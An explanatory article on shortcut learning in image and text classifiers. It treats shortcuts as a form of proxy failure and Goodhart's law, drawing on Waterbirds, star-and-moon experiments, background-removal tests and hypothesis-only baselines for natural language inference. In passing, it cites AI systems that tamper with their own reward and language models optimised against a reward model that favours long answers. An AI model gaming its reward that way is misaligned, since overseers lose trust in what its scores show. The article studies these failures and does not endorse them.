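# Shortcut learning in image and text classifiers as a case of proxy failure

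## What is shortcut learning?

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a model gets the right answers on its training data by using features its designers did not intend it to use. A network trained to recognise cows may respond to grass, because most photographs of cows contain grass, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped such failures from image recognition, language processing and other fields under this name. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use.

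Shortcuts also look like a case of proxy failure, the wider pattern in which a measure stops reflecting the goal behind it once someone optimises the measure. The goal of an animal classifier is to recognise the animal, but its training optimises agreement with a set of labels, which is easier to compute.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. In supervised training, developers supply examples with the correct answers, called labels. A neural network computes its predictions through layers of simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. Training often starts from random parameters. The network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far they are from the labels. Gradient descent then calculates how a slight change in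 each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After many such steps, the predictions match most or all of the labels.

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It seeks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

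where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. No term in this expression describes a cow. Two rules that fit the labels equally well have the same loss, whichever features they use. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, make the point with birds: a network that is to sort waterbirds from landbirds receives pictures and labels, and no account of what makes a bird a waterbird.

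A large network can memorise its training examples, so developers hold back some of the data as a test set and measure accuracy on that. They normally split the data at random, so the training and test examples come from the same source and are sampled in the same way. Statisticians describe such a test set as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with regard to the training set. A high score on it shows that the network has done more than memorise its examples, but does not show which features the network uses.

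### Stars, moons and four kinds of rule

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simple task. They made 4,000 training pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a star and half showing a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. A network can tell the two apart by shape, as people do, but it can also use location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.

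The rule a network learned depended on its design. The researchers first trained a fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer takes input from every unit of the layer before. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. On 2,000 new pictures in which stars and moons could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because it had learned to classify by location. This is unsurprising because such a network has separate weights for every pixel, and a single weighted sum that is positive over two quarters of the canvas and negative over the other two can separate the classes in the training pictures.

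A convolutional network scored 100% on both sets. Such networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and this one then averaged the filters' responses over all positions, which discards most of the information about where the object was. This design prevented the network from using the location rule, but the perfect score does not establish that it learned shape. An altered test exposes only the rules that the alteration breaks. The researchers describe changing only the object's position between the two sets, so counting white pixels would also have worked on the second set.

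The pictures with scattered stars and moons are an out-of-distribution test, a test on data that differ systematically from the training data. With such tests added to the usual ones, Geirhos and colleagues sort all possible decision rules into four kinds:

| Kind of rule | Training data | I.i.d. test | Out-of-distribution test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | Answer "star" whenever any pixel is white |
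| Overfitting solution | succeeds | fails | fails | Memorise each training picture |
| Shortcut solution | succeeds | succeeds | fails | Go by location |
| Intended solution | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | Go by shape |

An i.i.d. test, however large, cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. The test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so location and category are linked in the same way in both, and the location rule and the shape rule always give the same answer. Showing which rule the network follows requires a picture on which the two disagree, such as a star in the top left.

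Good out-of-distribution tests are harder to design than this example suggests. Geirhos and colleagues ask for a clear shift in the data and a well-defined intended answer, which rules out, for instance, testing an object classifier on white noise. They also want tests on which most current models struggle. Such tests suit research on remedies, but they are a poor guide to how often models fail in general, because they are chosen for the failures they produce.

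An intended solution relies on core features, which still predict the label when circumstances change, while a shortcut relies on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The data alone can't determine which features are core, because that depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that someone might want to classify birds by habitat, in which case the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. A feature can be spurious even if it matches the label in every training example.

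Spurious correlations have two origins in their account. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water more often than landbirds do. Others come from data collection, as would happen if only the waterbird pictures in a dataset carried a photographer's signature.

### Waterbirds, the standard test case

Researchers need a task whose spurious feature they know in advance to study shortcuts in controlled experiments. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built one called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Waterbirds has become the usual benchmark for new methods, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still used it.

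The bird photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 collection (CUB), which includes a pixel-level outline of each bird. Seabirds such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl such as mallards, became "waterbirds"; every other species became a "landbird". The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from another collection, Places. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds a land background, and the remaining 5% of each class have the opposite one. Class and background together define four groups:

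| Training pictures | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

Landbirds make up 77% of the 4,795 training pictures. Some later papers reverse the counts. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list 3,682 waterbirds and 1,113 landbirds, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same error. The original paper shows that landbirds are the majority, because it identifies the smallest group as waterbirds on land, with 56 pictures. The full counts in *ExMap* (2024) agree with the original paper.

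The labels also have a smaller flaw, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) traces to the script that built the dataset. The script searched the species names for strings of letters, found "tern" inside "Western", and labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds, although neither is one. A network that recognised every bird correctly would therefore be scored as wrong on both species.

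Average accuracy hides what happens in the small groups, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the classifier serves worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \Pr(\text{prediction} = \text{label} \mid \text{group } g)$$

A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of pictures in the training mix. But it would be wrong on every waterbird over land and every landbird over water, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. To measure accuracy on the rare groups properly, Sagawa and colleagues divided each class equally between the two backgrounds in the test set. When reporting averages, they weighted each group by its share of the training data.

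They used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network that had first been trained on other images. It classified every training picture correctly. Its accuracy on the test set was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. A classifier that used only the background would have averaged only about two points less, but it would have scored zero in the worst group. The network had therefore also learned something about the birds, which suggests that classifiers can rely on a shortcut to different degrees.

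Worst-group accuracy also varies widely with training details. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after one pass through the training data, it was 6.7%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings and kept the one that did best on the worst group of a validation set (data held back for such choices). With those settings, ERM reached 85.5%. Selecting this way requires someone to label the backgrounds in the validation set. When they selected by average accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points on average across four benchmarks. No single figure from Waterbirds therefore measures how strongly networks rely on backgrounds.

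### Early history

The idea of shortcut learning is older than neural networks. At the start of the twentieth century, a horse named Hans appeared to understand human language, a case covered in a book by Oskar Pfungst that was published in English in 1911. Steinmann and colleagues recount that careful examination had revealed that Hans relied on subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions, and that he stopped answering when he could not see a face.

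Computer science has a counterpart in the story of an army that trained a network to find tanks in photographs and discovered too late that it had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that the event probably never happened. In the earliest printed version in the collection, from 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a legend. Later versions differ on whether the tanks were hidden American ones or Soviet ones, and on whether the network had picked up on the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed.

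In 1964, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described a real system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs, but they mention no failure in their paper, and in related work their group removed differences in overall brightness from the images beforehand. The story most likely began with a remark from an audience member. In an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Ed Fredkin recalls attending a talk about a network that detected tanks and suggesting at the end that it had only learned to tell sunny pictures from cloudy ones. Branwen accepts that the problem in the story is real, but argues that the story exaggerates it and would rather people cited documented cases.

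Research on dataset bias provided documented cases of shortcut learning. In 2011 Torralba and Efros trained simple classifiers to name the collection a photograph came from. The classifiers could do this from coarse descriptions of edges and layout, as *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) recounts, which should be close to impossible if collections were fair samples of the visual world. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger and more varied collections. A modern network named the right collection for 84.7% of pictures it had not seen before, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. Large collections therefore still contain signatures that a network can detect when it is trained to tell the collections apart. The experiment does not test whether a network trained to recognise objects would use the same signatures.

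Researchers use several terms for closely related things. Steinmann and colleagues use "spurious correlation" for a property of the data and "shortcut" for a model's use of that property to make decisions. The distinction matters in practice because even when a dataset contains many spurious correlations, a network trained on it may use only some of them. "Clever Hans behaviour" means the same as taking a shortcut. "Confounder", a term from the study of causes, means a common cause of two things. For example, a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so habitat and label are correlated although neither causes the other.

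## In what sense is a shortcut a proxy failure?

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) proposed the term "proxy failure" for a pattern that economists, biologists and computer scientists had described under many separate names. The best-known name is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The paper's opening example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials afraid of plague paid residents for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people also began to see live rats without tails in the city, and some residents bred rats for the reward.

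In this account, a regulator is any person, institution or process that pursues a goal by giving feedback to agents. The regulator usually can't observe or reward the goal directly, so it bases the feedback on a proxy, which is some measurable output or property of the agents. In Hanoi the colonial government was the regulator, a smaller rat population was the goal, the residents were the agents and the number of tails was the proxy. An agent only needs several ways of producing the proxy, so that the feedback can act on them. It doesn't have to be a person, or conscious, or even active.

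Pressure towards proxy failure arises when two conditions hold. First, feedback must act on the proxy and have consequences for the agents, so that the system as a whole produces more of the proxy. Second, the system must be complex, meaning that many causal pathways lead to the proxy partly independently of the goal, or to the goal partly independently of the proxy. This is called the path-multiplicity condition.

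John and colleagues illustrate proxy failure with a diagram of three groups of causes. Causes in the first group, c1, serve the goal without changing the proxy, as better storage of food waste might have done in Hanoi. Those in c2 serve the goal and raise the proxy, such as killing a rat and handing in its tail. Those in c3 raise only the proxy, such as cutting off a tail and letting the rat go. The regulator rewards the proxy to encourage c2, but c3 earns the same reward, so activity tends to shift towards c3 and sometimes away from c1.

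The path-multiplicity condition includes the empirical claim that the more complex the causal network, the less likely maximising the proxy is to maximise the goal as well. John and colleagues admit that this "remains to be rigorously tested", and their support for it is indirect. Complex systems have more ways to fail, and a regulator has more trouble tracing the effects of each action. Such systems may also produce extreme outcomes more often. Actions that raise only the proxy often take fewer resources than actions that also serve the goal, and a complex system is more likely to contain such a low-resource action. This last argument depends on both the number of pathways and the resources they require.

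Even when both conditions hold, the proxy may fail only slightly or not at all, for instance if it has a direct causal link to the goal that nobody can fake. The term "proxy failure", modelled on "market failure", covers any divergence between proxy and goal, including a partial one.

### A classifier in these terms

The paper has little on machine learning. John and colleagues take from the field the lesson that proxy failure does not require anyone to game a measure on purpose, since optimising the proxy is enough, and they leave a full analysis of AI to other works. Their table of examples has four from AI: systems that find unethical strategies, systems that tamper with their own reward, social media platforms that maximise clicks, and websites that exploit search algorithms. None of these is a classifier learning from labels, so applying the account to shortcuts extends it to a new case.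 The parts correspond as follows:

| Term | Hanoi | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer rats | Recognising the bird |
| Proxy | Number of tails | Agreement with the training labels |
| Regulator | Colonial government | Training procedure, as set up by the developers |
| Agents | Residents | Features the network could use |
| Feedback | Cash reward | Gradient, which adjusts the weight on each feature |

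A classifier can use any feature or combination of features that predicts the training labels to raise its agreement with them, which is the proxy for recognising birds. Learning the bird's shape improves both recognition and agreement, while learning the background improves agreement without improving recognition. Learning to recognise birds in poses that no training picture shows would improve recognition without raising agreement on the training set. In Waterbirds, better recognition can lower agreement, because a network that correctly classifies the mislabelled Western Meadowlark disagrees with its label.

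Features can be treated as the agents in a proxy failure, much as two of the AI examples in the paper's table treat "potential strategies" and "potential outcomes" as agents. Addiction is an even closer parallel, because its agents are representations in the brain that compete for a limited resource without planning or cheating. Dopamine is the brain's proxy for the value of an action. Drugs raise dopamine directly, whatever the action is worth, so the connections behind drug use grow stronger.

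In a small model one can write the feedback down. Let a classifier add up features $x_j$ with weights $w_j$ to get a score $s = \sum_j w_j x_j$, and let the label $y$ be $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds. With the standard logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, one step of gradient descent changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_j = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, y_i\, x_{ij}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $n$ the number of examples and $q_i$ the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label for example $i$. A weight grows if its feature agrees with the label on examples that the classifier still gets wrong or is unsure about. The expression is the same for the bird's bill and for the water behind it. The factor $q_i$ also connects the features to one another. Once some of them have fitted an example, $q_i$ is close to zero, and that example hardly affects the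 weights of the rest. Features compete only in this sense.

Any classifier trained on labels therefore receives feedback on the proxy. Whether there are many paths to a good score on the proxy depends on the dataset and on what the network can compute.

### Goodhart's law or ordinary confounding?

One can accept this mapping and still object that it renames an old statistical problem, confounding, in which the bird's species is the common cause of habitat and label. In Hanoi, the reward changed the relation between tails and dead rats. Training a classifier involves no gaming and leaves the labels fixed, so background and label match just as often after training as before. The classifier also does well on new pictures from the same source, and the failure appears only when the data change. A person who wrote down the rule "water means waterbird", without optimising anything, would make the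 same mistakes about a gull in a forest.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post on LessWrong, makes a related objection to broad uses of Goodhart's law. Height is correlated with skill at basketball, but picking the tallest person will not find the best player. The post argues that this is only imperfect correlation, because height was a rough measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse a measure among tall people. It would reserve the term "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

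John and colleagues partly answer this. Neither of their conditions requires intention or a moving target. Passive agents are enough, because a system that explores at random and keeps whatever raises the proxy will eventually find the most efficient ways to raise it, whatever their effect on the goal. They also note that a proxy can reflect only a finite set of environments, which for an AI system is its training environment, while the number of possible future environments is unlimited. An image classifier encounters one of these future environments when it is shown a cow on a beach.

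They also argue that optimisation steers a system towards environments in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal, as when paying for rat tails led people to breed rats. This does not apply to a classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs, because training does not add pictures of cows on beaches. The environment changes when someone uses the classifier somewhere new.

A further reply turns on which correlation breaks down. Across photographs, the correlation between background and label stays the same during training. Across networks, the correlation between label agreement and recognition need not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formalise the law in a way that fits this second reading. They start with a large set of options $\omega$, which may be research papers, plans or the weights of a neural network. Each option has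 a true score $G$ and a measured score $M$, which differ by a discrepancy $\xi$:

$$M(\omega) = G(\omega) + \xi(\omega)$$

Making the measure a target means keeping only the options with the highest $M$, without changing the options themselves. Goodhart's law applies if $M$ and $G$ are correlated across the whole set but uncorrelated, or negatively correlated, among the options that remain.

Now let the options be all possible settings of a network's parameters, and let both scores be accuracies, with $M$ measured on the training labels and $G$ on birds in all kinds of places. Most settings do no better than chance, and across all settings a higher $M$ will probably go with a higher $G$. But training picks settings from the extreme top of the range of $M$. A network that fits every training label has $M = 1$, so $\xi = 1 - G$, and other features have made up for any shortfall in its recognition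 of birds. Since $M$ is the same for all such networks, it can't be used to distinguish good ones from bad ones. For example, Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on stars and moons, and both matched all the training labels, but only one still worked when the objects could appear anywhere.

So a fixed target can suffer proxy failure if Goodhart's law is about selection among models. El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply their model to supervised learning more narrowly. Their goal is average performance on the distribution that supplied the training examples, so the gap between $M$ and $G$ is overfitting. Their model covers shortcuts only if the goal also includes performance on images from other sources. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) takes roughly this step. It discusses shortcut learning as a form of misgeneralisation and treats the finite training set as a second source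 of misspecification, besides the difficulty of writing down what a developer wants. Far more rules fit a finite set of examples than are optimal for the world at large, so a rule that fits well may not be an optimal one.

Confounding explains why the background predicts the label, while proxy failure explains why a network selects the background when the shape of the bird predicts the label too. The distinction matters only if the two descriptions lead to different expectations. If confounding were the whole explanation, the strength of each feature's correlation with the label should determine how far a network relies on it. If the path-multiplicity condition is right, the number of features correlated with the label and the range of functions the network can compute should matter as well.

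### How far the proxy diverges

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, the harm from selection depends on how often large discrepancies occur between the measure and the goal. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options fades extremely slowly. If large discrepancies are more common than that, even mild selection can do harm. By their estimate, a measure with a 0.9 correlation to the goal is then safe only for picking roughly the top half of the options. Safely picking the top 1%, which is still far less selective than gradient descent, takes a correlation of 0.99995.

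These estimates assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. That is false for a classifier that fits every label, because the two then add up to a fixed total. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. They call the outcome benign if the measure stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. These names are useful for classifiers too, although the theorems concern scores that can grow without limit and so do not transfer directly to accuracies.

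By that criterion, the standard-trained network on Waterbirds looks like a case of weak Goodhart. It matched every training label but still misclassified many pictures in the group where it was least accurate. Under strong Goodhart, more training would have lowered accuracy on that group. But in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, accuracy on that group was far lower when they stopped training early, so optimizing the proxy further helped the goal.

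Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* adopts the term "proxy failure" and draws a similar distinction between two kinds of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the value given up by maximising the proxy instead of the goal. Actual proxy loss is the value lost relative to the starting point. A network with random parameters recognises nothing, so learning shortcuts from that starting point causes an ideal loss but hardly ever an actual one. Harm also has a different source in Neth's model, where resources are limited and improving what the proxy covers takes them away from everything it leaves out. In a classifier, the closest equivalent to these limited resources is the remaining error $q_i$, because features that fit an example early leave little of it for other features.

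### When people respond to the classifier

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. The paper includes cases where the measure has several causes and the goal relates to only some of them. A network that can raise its agreement with the labels by using the background fits this description. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, which the paper connects with out-of-sample prediction in machine learning. Both types require selection but no intervention in the world, so both are possible with fixed labels.

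Learning a shortcut is a case of regressional Goodhart. The shortcut's failure on unfamiliar data resembles extremal Goodhart, except that new data, rather than selection, lead into the unfamiliar region. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) relates the difference between the two types to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, which is also roughly the difference between an i.i.d. test and an out-of-distribution test.

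The remaining types require someone to act. In causal Goodhart, a person intervenes to raise the measure, but this does not advance the goal; Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents manipulate the measure for their own purposes. Neither happens while a network trains on a fixed dataset, but a shortcut can make both possible. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with a reward model, a network that learns to score the answers of a language model. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to score answers by their length, which is an ordinary shortcut. Once someone selects answers for their score, the answers get longer without getting better.

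People may also change their own data in response to a classifier's decisions, a setting that Majka and El-Mhamdi mention from earlier work by Hennessy and Goodhart. If a spam filter relies on certain words, spammers learn to avoid them, and the words stop predicting spam because the filter uses them. Since the spam itself changes, a filter can fail even if its training data represented all the email in the world on the day it went into service. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that tests on fixed datasets cannot detect this kind of feedback. A bird classifier that relies on habitat does not face this problem, because birds do not change their habitat in response to the classifier.

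### Many weak cues against one good one

A short calculation illustrates how the number of paths could matter when no single path is very good. Suppose the shape of the bird indicates the right label in 95% of training pictures, with poor views accounting for the rest. The pictures also contain an odd number $k$ of spurious cues, each of which is right 80% of the time. For a given label, every cue errs independently of the other cues and of the shape. The shape therefore has the highest predictivity, meaning that it indicates the label more reliably in the training data than any other single feature. A majority vote of the cues is right with probability

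$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, 0.8^{\,j}\; 0.2^{\,k-j}$$

The vote is right 80% of the time with one cue, 89.6% with three, 94.2% with five, 96.7% with seven and 98.8% with eleven. It therefore overtakes the core feature, shape, which is right 95% of the time, at seven cues. With seven or more cues, feedback on label agreement would favour the vote if a network had to choose between the two. When the correlations vanish, each cue is right half the time and so is the vote, however many cues it includes, while shape is still right 95% of the time.

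In practice a network can use both. The rule with the highest possible label agreement adds up all the evidence and weights each feature by the logarithm of its odds of being right. That is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ for the shape and $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ for each cue. The cues therefore overrule the shape whenever the cues against it outnumber those in its favour by three or more. If this rule stays the same while the cues lose their correlation with the label, the results are:

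| Number of cues | Vote of cues alone, training data | Best combined rule, training data | Same combined rule, cues uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 96.8% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 98.0% | 78.1% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 98.8% | 74.6% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 70.3% |

One weak cue does no harm, because it can never override the shape. With eleven weak cues, the combined rule scores 4.6 percentage points higher than the shape alone on the training data but 24.7 points lower on the new data. The failure is partial, as in the Waterbirds experiments, and it grows with the number of cues even though no single cue gets stronger.

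Much of this depends on the cues being independent. Suppose that all cues are right or wrong together in a fraction $r$ of the pictures and err independently in the rest. The correlation between any two cues is then $r$, and their vote is right with probability $0.8r + (1-r)P_k$. With $r = 0.2$, eleven cues reach 95.1%, about level with the shape. With $r$ above 0.25, no number of cues can beat the shape, because the vote's accuracy cannot exceed $1 - 0.2r$. At $r = 1$ the cues are copies of one another, and their vote stays at 80%. Dependence can also help. If no two of three cues ever err on the same picture, their vote is always right, because at least two of them are.

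Cues in real photographs often depend on one another. Open water, a visible horizon and the absence of trees all come from the same scene, so together they may have little more effect than one path. John and colleagues require only that paths be partly independent of the goal. For the number of paths to have the effect it has in this example, the paths must also be partly independent of one another.

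The fall to 50% is also a worst case, because it assumes that every cue fails at once. If only five of eleven cues lose their correlation with the label, the vote is still right 88.7% of the time. Using many independent cues may protect a classifier against small changes in the data but leave it exposed to large ones.

### Four predictions and a rival

Nearly every classifier learns from feedback on label agreement, so the first of the two conditions hardly varies from one to the next. A test of the account has to vary the paths. Four predictions follow from it:

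1. More paths mean more shortcut use. If a dataset offers more spurious features that predict the label, and the core feature stays the same, networks should rely on the core feature less.
2. Data that decouple the paths from the label reduce shortcut use. A cue that is right only half the time across the training set gets a weight of zero in the combined rule above. Adding more pictures with the old correlations should not help.
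3. Models that can compute more paths use more shortcuts. A feature is a path only for a network that can extract it. For the convolutional network in the stars-and-moons task, location was not one.
4. Closing one path diverts learning to another. Developers who remove a spurious feature leave the feedback as it was, and the remaining spurious features still raise label agreement. With two of the eleven cues gone, a vote of the other nine is right 98.0% of the time, which is still better than the shape.

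The rival view is that a network's reliance on shortcuts depends on how easy they are to learn, not on how many there are. The majority-vote calculation ignores ease because it treats every feature as ready to use, but a network has to learn to extract each one from raw pixels or words. It may rely on the feature that is easiest to extract, which is the one with the highest availability. In that case, a single vivid background could do as much damage as twenty faint cues, and adding cues that are harder to learn than the core feature would change nothing.

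On both views, decoupling the shortcut from the label should help. The same is true if shortcuts are plain confounding, so success with more varied data cannot decide between them. The two views differ more on expressivity, the range of functions a model can compute. If models learn whichever feature is easiest, a more expressive model might rely less on shortcuts, because the bird's shape may be easier for it to extract. The views also differ on what happens after developers remove a shortcut. If ease decides, the model should move to the next easiest feature, which may well be the core feature.

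In ordinary datasets, the number of spurious paths is hard to separate from how easy they are. Suppose that each spurious path has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of being easier than the core feature. The chance that at least one is easier is $1 - 0.9^k$ for $k$ paths, which is 10% for one path, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Shortcut use would therefore rise with the number of paths even if ease alone determined it, much as John and colleagues expect complex systems to contain more actions that take little effort. To tell the two views apart, an experiment must either add paths without making the easiest one easier or change how easy a path is while keeping the number fixed.

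## How many paths to the label do real datasets offer?

Nobody can list every feature of a photograph or sentence that predicts its label, so researchers have to estimate the number of paths in a real dataset indirectly. They can hide the evidence a classifier is meant to use and measure the accuracy that remains. They can also test whether networks can predict labels that should not be predictable from the data, or train the same model many times and check whether runs with equal scores learned different rules.

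### Photographs without their subject

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) removed the objects from photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. In one version, they replaced the whole rectangle around the object with copies of the surrounding background. This hides the object's shape, which would still be visible if they had only blacked out the object along its outline. Networks trained on background-only pictures classified about 40 to 50% of new pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

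So there is a path through the background, but a network that can also see the object might not use it. Xiao and colleagues tested this with networks trained on complete pictures. Those trained on the nine classes classified 42 to 46% of the background-only pictures correctly, compared with 12 to 21% for those trained on the whole of ImageNet. The researchers also pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was lower on backgrounds from random classes than on backgrounds from the object's own class, by 13 to 22 points for the nine-class networks and 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet ones. The researchers suspected that ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of pictures explained the difference between the two groups of networks, but a preliminary check supported neither explanation.

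*Noise or Signal* treats the background as one thing, though it contains many cues. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for much smaller cues in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They repeatedly masked the pixels that mattered least to a trained network's confidence until only 5% were left, about 51 out of 1,024. Four people classified images from the remaining pixels correctly 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. New networks trained and tested on only such pixels were 92.5% to 95.0% accurate, within about a point of networks that saw full pictures.

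These scores may exaggerate how much 51 pixels reveal. The network that selected the pixels had seen the whole picture and kept those that supported its prediction, so their positions can encode that prediction. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels still scored 50 to 54%, five times the rate for guessing, although some of those pixels belong to the object.

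Carter and colleagues also tested whether different networks rely on the same pixels. One network classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second network of the same design, trained on the same pictures from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on those subsets. Yet new networks trained on subsets selected by a different design did well. The patterns were therefore available to all the networks, but each relied on its own. The researchers conclude that classifying CIFAR-10 is a "highly underdetermined problem". However, the low score on another network's pixels may also be due to the heavy masking, which is itself a large change to the data. Networks trained on full pictures fell to chance on randomly masked ones.

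Some researchers run the opposite test by removing the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise. Using several fills is sensible because none is neutral. For example, a network may associate a white background with product photos.

### Sentence pairs with one sentence missing

Similar tests for text mostly use natural language inference, in which a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how the second relates to the first. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral). None of these labels makes sense without the premise, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should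 do no better than always choosing the most common label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone in ten datasets. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and no better on the other four. On one of the six, which asks about the roles people play in an event, it also beat the best published system, which had access to both sentences.

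| Dataset | What the classifier sees | Accuracy | Guessing or commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ImageNet classes | Background only | 40–50% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random 5% of pixels | 50–54% | 10% |
| SNLI | Hypothesis only | 67–69% | 34% |
| MultiNLI | Hypothesis only | 52–56% | 35–36% |
| Roles in an event (SPR) | Hypothesis only | 87% | 65% |

The cues come from the way people made the data. For SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many wrote contradictions the quickest way, by adding a negation or saying that someone active in the premise was asleep. They took similar shortcuts for the other labels, adding a purpose or a reason to make a hypothesis neutral, and replacing a specific word with a general one for entailment, as in the dog example from the SNLI instructions. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that this example influenced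 the writers, because "outdoors" and "animal" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished dataset.

Length is a cue too. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words and punctuation marks are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. Most of the word cues are rare. None of the five words that point most strongly to contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. A classifier therefore needs many cues, each helping with a few examples, to reach two-thirds accuracy. The calculation in the previous section also used many weak cues, but each of them was present in every picture.

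Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier could still often infer the label from the model-written hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those from other language models than on the human-written ones in SNLI, so text from different models may share patterns that human writing lacks.

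### Available and used

A high score without the premise shows that the hypothesis alone offers a path to the label. Gururangan and colleagues also argued that the leading systems of the time relied heavily on that path. They divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three systems that read both sentences scored 92 to 93% on SNLI's easy pairs but only 69 to 73% on its hard pairs.

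Despite the gap, these systems must have been using the premise much of the time, because they scored about 70% on the hard pairs. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on those pairs by definition, so a system that followed the same cues and ignored the premise would also score close to zero. Some hard pairs may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the cues, which would explain part of the gap.

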